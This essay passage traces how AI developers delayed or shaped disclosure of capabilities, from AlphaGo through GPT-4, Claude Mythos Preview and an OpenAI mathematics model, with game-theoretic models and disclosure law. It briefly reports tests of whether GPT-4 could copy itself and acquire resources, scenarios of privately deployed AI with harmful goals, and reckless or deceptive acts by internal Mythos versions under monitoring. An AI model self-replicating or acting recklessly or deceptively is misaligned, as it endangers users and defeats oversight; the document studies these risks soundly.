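Bostrom raises a serious objection to his own point. In his 2016 model with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, developers who know one another's capabilities take more risks, even if the knowledge does not help them build anything. A developer who sees a rival close behind has more reason to neglect safety. Bostrom therefore calls the effect of openness about capabilities mixed. A reply published by the Future of Life Institute argues for a compromise, since complete secrecy and complete openness both look dangerous.

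A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), reaches a more favourable conclusion about transparency. It models two firms that choose how fast to improve their AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Each earns more when its own AI improves and less when its rival's does.

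Both firms can agree to advance at speed g, each threatening to race if the other does. In one version of the model, however, a firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag L. A firm that secretly starts racing can then build a lead of

(1 − g) × L

before its rival responds. A longer lag makes cheating more profitable, and the agreement becomes harder to keep.

The effect is easy to calculate if the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. With g = 0.5, a disaster rate of 0.75, and the profit and discount rates from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, keeping to the agreement is worth 0.400 per unit of a firm's initial profit.

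| Lag before the rival notices | Value of cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 0.364 |
| 0.1 | 0.380 |
| 0.27 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.418 |

The agreement holds up to a lag of about 0.27 and fails beyond it. The lag matters only at intermediate levels of risk. If the risk is low enough, the firms race however quickly they can see each other's progress, and if it is high enough, they can hold back at any lag.

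The two models disagree about transparency mainly because they differ in what firms can do with the information. Fudenberg and Koh classify the 2016 model as one in which each developer decides only once, so learning that a rival is close can only add pressure. In their own model, firms keep watching and responding to each other, which lets them reward restraint. Which model fits real companies depends on whether those companies could slow down together and check that the others had done so.

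Fudenberg and Koh treat the lag as fixed, but DeepMind chose when to announce its result. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models that choice. Two firms race through two stages, and a firm that completes the first can announce it, delay the news or conceal it. In an earlier model by Choi, one firm's early success always helps its rival, because it suggests that the problem is easier than it looked. In the 2016 model, where firms can hide their successes, technology may spread between them only if one completes the first stage soon after the race begins.

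Fan's defeat was this kind of intermediate success. If DeepMind had announced it in October, Facebook would have learned that a program could already beat a professional, even if DeepMind had said nothing about how. No document shows that DeepMind reasoned this way.

Real secrecy also tends to be less complete than in these models. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal. Participants also named forces against secrecy, including leaks, boasting and the wish to make money. Hassabis's hint to De Toffoli was a mild case of boasting, but it was too vague to correct anyone's forecast.

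### What the delay bought and what it cost

The delay gave Nature's reviewers time to examine the work and let DeepMind publish a full account of the method on the day it announced the result. Other programmers could assess the new ideas at once and begin planning their own versions, whereas a press release in October would have given them only a score and five game records.

The full account also helped people forecast the next match. Brundage used DeepMind's tests to plot AlphaGo's rating against the number of GPUs. He extended the line from two seconds of thinking per move to the equivalent of about five minutes, which gave a rating of about 3,500, roughly Lee's level. The day before the match, he gave AlphaGo "a very good chance", partly because Hassabis seemed confident and DeepMind was still improving the program. His estimate was probably too high, because he assumed that extra computation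 would keep helping as much as before, and DeepMind's tests show diminishing returns. But the published data gave him a better basis for a forecast than the professionals had from reading old games.

Because of the delay, Lee and his colleagues lost more than three months in which they could have studied AlphaGo, and other programmers spent those months unaware that the main obstacle had been overcome. If forecasters had known earlier, they might have corrected their estimates and been less confident about the Seoul match, although they would still have had to guess how fast AlphaGo was improving.

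DeepMind's secrecy did little harm because AlphaGo could only play Go and put nobody at risk. Nobody had to pass a law, protect a computer network or change a safety plan because a program could beat Fan. Bostrom argues for openness about capabilities because it gives people time to adapt to a technology that will affect them, but three months made little difference to how Go players adapted.

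## Later systems whose results were held back

After the Fan Hui match, which stayed secret for 110 days, DeepMind held back news of two stronger versions of AlphaGo. Since 2022, companies that make language models have held back systems with far wider uses than Go. In several of these cases, the public heard about a system before being able to use it, so it helps to distinguish the announcement date from the release date.

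### Sixty games under another name

On 29 December 2016 an unknown player using the names Magister and Master began beating professionals on the Korean Go server Tygem, and then on the Chinese server Fox. *Mysterious Tygem user Master(P) turns out to be AlphaGo* (Bambusch, 2017) listed Shi Yue and the top players of Korea and China among those beaten. By 4 January the player had won 60 games. The player may also have tied a game in which Chen Yaoye's connection failed, according to some reports cited in Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players*.

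DeepMind had hidden the games against Fan, but this time anyone could watch, and DeepMind hid only who was playing. Go players therefore learned at once that something could beat the best of them at fast Go. "It's extremely impressive whoever/whatever it is," said Jon Diamond. Gu Li, who had lost to it, offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) to any human who could beat it. Most players guessed that it was a program, since a person that strong would hardly have been unknown. They were less sure whose it was, because teams in China and South Korea were also trying to build one.

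China Daily's *Secret identity of Go 'master' revealed* (2017) reported that the account sent the message "I'm AlphaGo's Aja Huang" before the last game, against Gu. Hassabis confirmed on Twitter that the player was AlphaGo. It was a new prototype that DeepMind had entered in unofficial games "to check that it's working as well as we hoped", according to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (2017).

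The program's name came out six days after its first online game. DeepMind must have known from private tests that the prototype was strong, but it has given no date for them. DeepMind took much longer to explain the method. Okun reported from Wuzhen that on 24 May, 140 days after the name came out, Silver told an audience that DeepMind had trained both of the program's networks on games that earlier versions had played against themselves.

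The anonymous games were in one respect a better test than the match in Seoul. A player who wins 95% of the time would win 60 games in a row less than once in twenty tries, so Master's true winning rate in such games was probably above 95%. AlphaGo's four wins in five games against Lee Sedol were much weaker evidence. The anonymous games were fast, though, and Rémi Coulom pointed out that speed favours computers, though he expected a strong correlation with results in slow games. DeepMind also ran the test without asking its opponents, who don't seem to have minded much. AlphaGo had played only about a dozen public games before, and the British player Niall Cardin thought it "fantastic" to have so many new ones to study.

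### AlphaGo Zero and the match with Ke Jie

AlphaGo Zero, the version that learned without human games, was disclosed after a longer delay than AlphaGo Fan. Nature received its paper, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, on 7 April 2017, accepted it on 13 September and published it on 18 October. Publication came 194 days after receipt, compared with 77 for the first AlphaGo paper. Review and revision took 159 of those days, almost three times as long as for the first paper.

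Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, played AlphaGo Master in Wuzhen in the last week of May, more than six weeks after DeepMind had submitted the new paper, so Master's successor already existed in some form. How strong that successor was in April is uncertain, because authors often add results during review. The announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis 2017), reported that the program had beaten the version that played Lee by 100 games to 0 after three days of training, and had overtaken Master after 40 days. It gave no dates for either run.

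The public had some warning, since on 27 May DeepMind (2017) promised "one final academic paper later this year" about making its algorithms more efficient and more general. A careful reader could have expected a better program, but not one that started from random moves. The outsiders who knew more were presumably Nature's reviewers. Fan Hui, who had been the outsider in 2015, is listed in the announcement among the people who did the work.

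AI researchers reacted more to AlphaGo Zero's method than to its strength. Pedro Domingos, who wrote a popular book on machine learning, said in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) that its roughly 5 million games of self-play were "vastly more" than Lee had needed to become a champion. Paul Christiano estimated that AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead of the old trend, much further than AlphaGo Fan. Yet it could not cause the same kind of shock, because there was no human player left to beat and few people had any expectation about how soon one program would beat another by 100 games to 0.

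### GPT-4 and the order of releases

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company had been preparing it for launch since early August 2022, so training of the underlying model had apparently ended by then, about seven months before the release. OpenAI spent six of those months on safety research, risk assessment and repeated changes to the model.

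During those months OpenAI released a weaker system, ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022. It ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI had finished training early that year. GPT-4 followed 104 days later. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-3.5 scored 70.0% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. To the public this looked like three and a half months of progress, but inside OpenAI the two models were perhaps half a year apart.

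Rare announcements can make steady progress look like a leap, and changes in release delays can also distort how fast progress appears. OpenAI held GPT-3.5 back longer than GPT-4, so less time passed between their public releases than between their completion. Outsiders who judge by release dates will overestimate the pace of progress when a company's delays shorten and underestimate it when they lengthen.

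Some people had used GPT-4 before its release without knowing it. Microsoft confirmed on release day that the chatbot in its Bing search engine had been running on an early version for five weeks. Much like Master's opponents, these users could judge the system's output but had not been told what it was.

Many more outsiders knew about GPT-4 before it was announced than had known about AlphaGo. OpenAI had over 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk try to make the model misbehave. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources.

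OpenAI also asked forecasters how the launch would affect competition among AI companies. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the release less would reduce the risk of speeding up the race. OpenAI did not wait, but the consultation is documentary evidence that it weighed how the timing of an announcement would affect its rivals. Such evidence is missing for DeepMind in 2015.

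The GPT-4 report gave test scores and described risks, but left out the model's size, design, hardware and training data. OpenAI cited competition and safety. DeepMind had held AlphaGo back for half as long and then explained how it worked, so a longer delay does not necessarily lead to a fuller account.

OpenAI's staff had less reason than outsiders to be surprised by GPT-4. They had predicted some of its results, including its score on a set of programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. Other abilities were harder to predict. Outsiders had no smaller models to measure, and forecasters in a contest to predict test scores for 2023 guessed too low.

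### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another general-purpose language model, available across the company on 24 February 2026. It announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, in its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. Before February, early signs during training had suggested that the model would be very capable. Anthropic was worried enough by these signs to review the model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before.

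After the announcement, Anthropic gave access only to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, and only for defensive security work. Its main reason was that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Attackers could have used this ability as easily as defenders. Anthropic stated that its safety policy did not require the restriction, so another company, or Anthropic on another occasion, could have decided differently.

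Outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model before the announcement. Their tests covered cyberattacks, loss of human control, weapons and manipulation. The outsiders who knew about AlphaGo before its announcement were a referee, an opponent and some journal reviewers, and none of them was responsible for warning anyone.

No public record shows whether AlphaGo's progress was sudden inside DeepMind or only looked sudden from outside. Anthropic did publish evidence on this question for Mythos Preview. On the company's own version of an index that combines many tests, the model improved more than the earlier trend would have predicted, so the jump does not seem to have been only an effect of secrecy. However, outsiders cannot repeat the measurement on versions they never had.

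Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks of its models. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most capable model covered in the last report before the announcement. Anthropic's policy requires these reports to cover an internal model only if the company itself determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

Anthropic changed its approach with its next model of this class. In June 2026 it described Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model, and said it did this because of the model's powerful capabilities (Anthropic, 2026).

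### A proof from an unreleased model

OpenAI's mathematics model reverses the pattern of 2015. The company published what the model had found almost immediately and kept the model to itself.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually exact timeline. Training had been under way since 28 August when, on 1 September, OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on several famous problems. One was whether a smooth fluid flow, as described by the Navier–Stokes equations, can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians had been trying to answer this for about 90 years. On 5 September, about 88 hours after starting, the agents had a proof that such a breakdown can occur. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step, and check it. OpenAI published the result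 on 8 September, three days after the agents found it.

The company had done this before. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research problems. In August, the company published ten new results from Astra, then unreleased, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. On 6 October, four weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* added 722 manuscripts from the same model, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

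After the reports of February and August, mathematicians who followed the news should have expected more strong results. The Navier–Stokes announcement in September still came as a shock, evidently because the result was much harder than the earlier ones. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach that the proof uses, told Scientific American, "If it's done, that will be a big surprise for us."

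Competition probably helped keep the delay short. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that two of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, had been solved. It later connected the rumour with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic. After checking its proof, OpenAI offered the two a joint announcement. They turned out to have solved a related problem about the simpler Euler equations, and Buckmaster made this public the night before OpenAI's announcement.

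Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about the pair's progress and adopted their method, according to Scientific American. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied this and said the company's model had solved its version of the Euler problem by a totally different method. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before the pair released it. But it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treated the dispute as a test of whether scientists can safely use these companies' tools on unpublished work.

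The dispute is hard to settle because the model and its training data are secret. Anyone can now check the proof, just as anyone could replay Fan's games, but only OpenAI can examine where the proof's ideas came from. Even the proof could not be checked at first, because OpenAI described its result to reporters on a call before publishing it, as The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* noted.

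Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that about 10,000 agents had worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. OpenAI said people moved agents to the more promising problem and passed useful ideas between groups. People without access to the model cannot tell how much this direction mattered.

### Unreleased models at work inside companies

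In October 2015 DeepMind could use AlphaGo only to play Go, but a developer can use a language model to write software, run experiments and help build its successor while the public does not know the model exists.

This changes how far a delay sets outsiders back. Suppose a company holds a model back for six months. If its research continues at the usual speed, outsiders fall six months behind. If the hidden model doubles the speed of research, they fall a year behind and have no way to notice the change. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that the model could not compress two years of progress into one, but held this view with less confidence than for any earlier model.

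In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, described two dangers of AI systems that companies keep private. A company might put a system with harmful goals to work on AI research, where it could influence later systems. Or a company might gain so much from its private models that it became extremely powerful before any government noticed. They observed that other industries have to follow safety rules for dangerous products well before selling them, and recommended that AI companies extend their safety policies to internal use and tell selected outsiders about that use. Their scenarios are arguments about what could happen, and they wrote before most of the 2026 evidence existed.

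Mythos Preview provides some of that evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour appeared only after the 24-hour review, when staff were already using the model under monitoring. Anthropic had been most worried about long tasks on networked computers, which are hard to reproduce in a short test. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. The company said the final version was greatly improved, though not free of reckless or deceptive acts.

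Using the model internally in the weeks before release let Anthropic find and reduce faults that customers would otherwise have encountered. But it also exposed Anthropic's staff and systems to those faults, along with anyone whose computers the model could reach.

### What the law requires before release

No law required DeepMind to report Fan's defeat, and none would today, because the new rules on advanced AI apply only to systems that use far more computation than AlphaGo did, such as the largest language models.

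California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework that also addresses risks from internal use, and a report on each new model by the time they deploy it. "Deploy" here means making the model available for outsiders to use, which excludes giving it to testers. For models in internal use, a developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets itself. These summaries are not public. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death.

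New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026 it follows California's law closely, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The European Union's AI Act applies earlier in a model's development. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 operations in training, or of learning that it will, so the notice can be due before training ends. Developers that follow a voluntary code of practice also send the EU's AI Office a detailed risk report when the model goes on the European market. The Act's preamble exempts a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is debatable whether a model that writes much of a company's commercial software would qualify.

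These rules would have made little difference to when the public heard of the 2026 models. Under SB 53, Anthropic did not have to announce Mythos Preview when staff began using it in February. It had to publish only once partners received the model in April, and the system card came out then anyway. OpenAI could publish hundreds of the mathematics model's results without a report on the model itself, because it had not given outsiders access to it. Some officials may learn of a hidden model earlier than they would have in 2015, but the public has no right to be told.

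### Reasons to wait and reasons to tell

Security is the best reason to delay a release. If a model can break into widely used software, a general release gives criminals that ability on the day programmers first hear of the flaws. Giving the model to the software's maintainers early lets them fix the flaws first.

Testing is another good reason to hold back results, and it applies to nearly every system. According to their developers, GPT-4 and Mythos Preview both improved between their first versions and their public ones. Nature's reviewers played a similar but smaller part in the delay in announcing AlphaGo.

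Both of these are reasons to withhold the model, but a company can do that and still announce the model's existence. People need to know about a system to prepare for it, even if they cannot use it. Anthropic published more than 200 pages about Mythos Preview while refusing general access to it. OpenAI said it published the Navier–Stokes proof because the world should know about the pace of progress and what to expect from coming models.

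The argument about competition is harder to answer, because news alone can help a rival. A rumour of someone else's success prompted OpenAI to start work on the Millennium problems, although it revealed no method and was partly wrong. If the forecasters who advised OpenAI about GPT-4 were right, heavily publicised announcements can also lead companies to rush and take less care.

A confidential report to a government avoids most of this, because officials can prepare while rivals hear nothing. California has taken roughly this approach to internal use. But a confidential report does not help the outside researchers, programmers and ordinary users who would also have to adapt, and it relies on companies' own assessments of their models. A short public notice that a much stronger model exists, with test results but no method, would help more people. It would also tell rivals that such a model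 is possible, but they will learn that at release anyway.

The table compares the six cases. The gap is the time from the earliest documented date the developer had the result to the date the public learned of it, so several figures are minimums.

| System | Developer knew | Public learned | Gap | Outsiders who knew earlier | Published with the news | Were observers surprised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
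| AlphaGo Fan | 9 October 2015 | 27 January 2016 | 110 days | Fan, the referee, a Nature editor, reviewers, later Lee Sedol | Paper and five game records | Yes, both Go players and programmers |
| AlphaGo Master | By 29 December 2016 | Identity on 4 January 2017, games at once | 6 days | None named | Identity only; method in May | Yes, by its strength; many had guessed it was a program |
| AlphaGo Zero | By 7 April 2017 | 18 October 2017 | 194 days | Nature's reviewers | Paper and game records | Mainly by its learning without human games |
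| GPT-4 | About August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months | Over 50 expert testers, forecasters, Microsoft | The model, test scores and a risk report, but no method | Yes, forecasters had guessed too low |
| Claude Mythos Preview | By 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 42 days | Government and other testers | Risk report; access for partners only | Anthropic itself reported gains above its trend |
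| OpenAI's mathematics model | 5 September 2026 (proof) | 8 September 2026 | 3 days | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Proof and Lean files, but no access to the model | Yes, including specialists |
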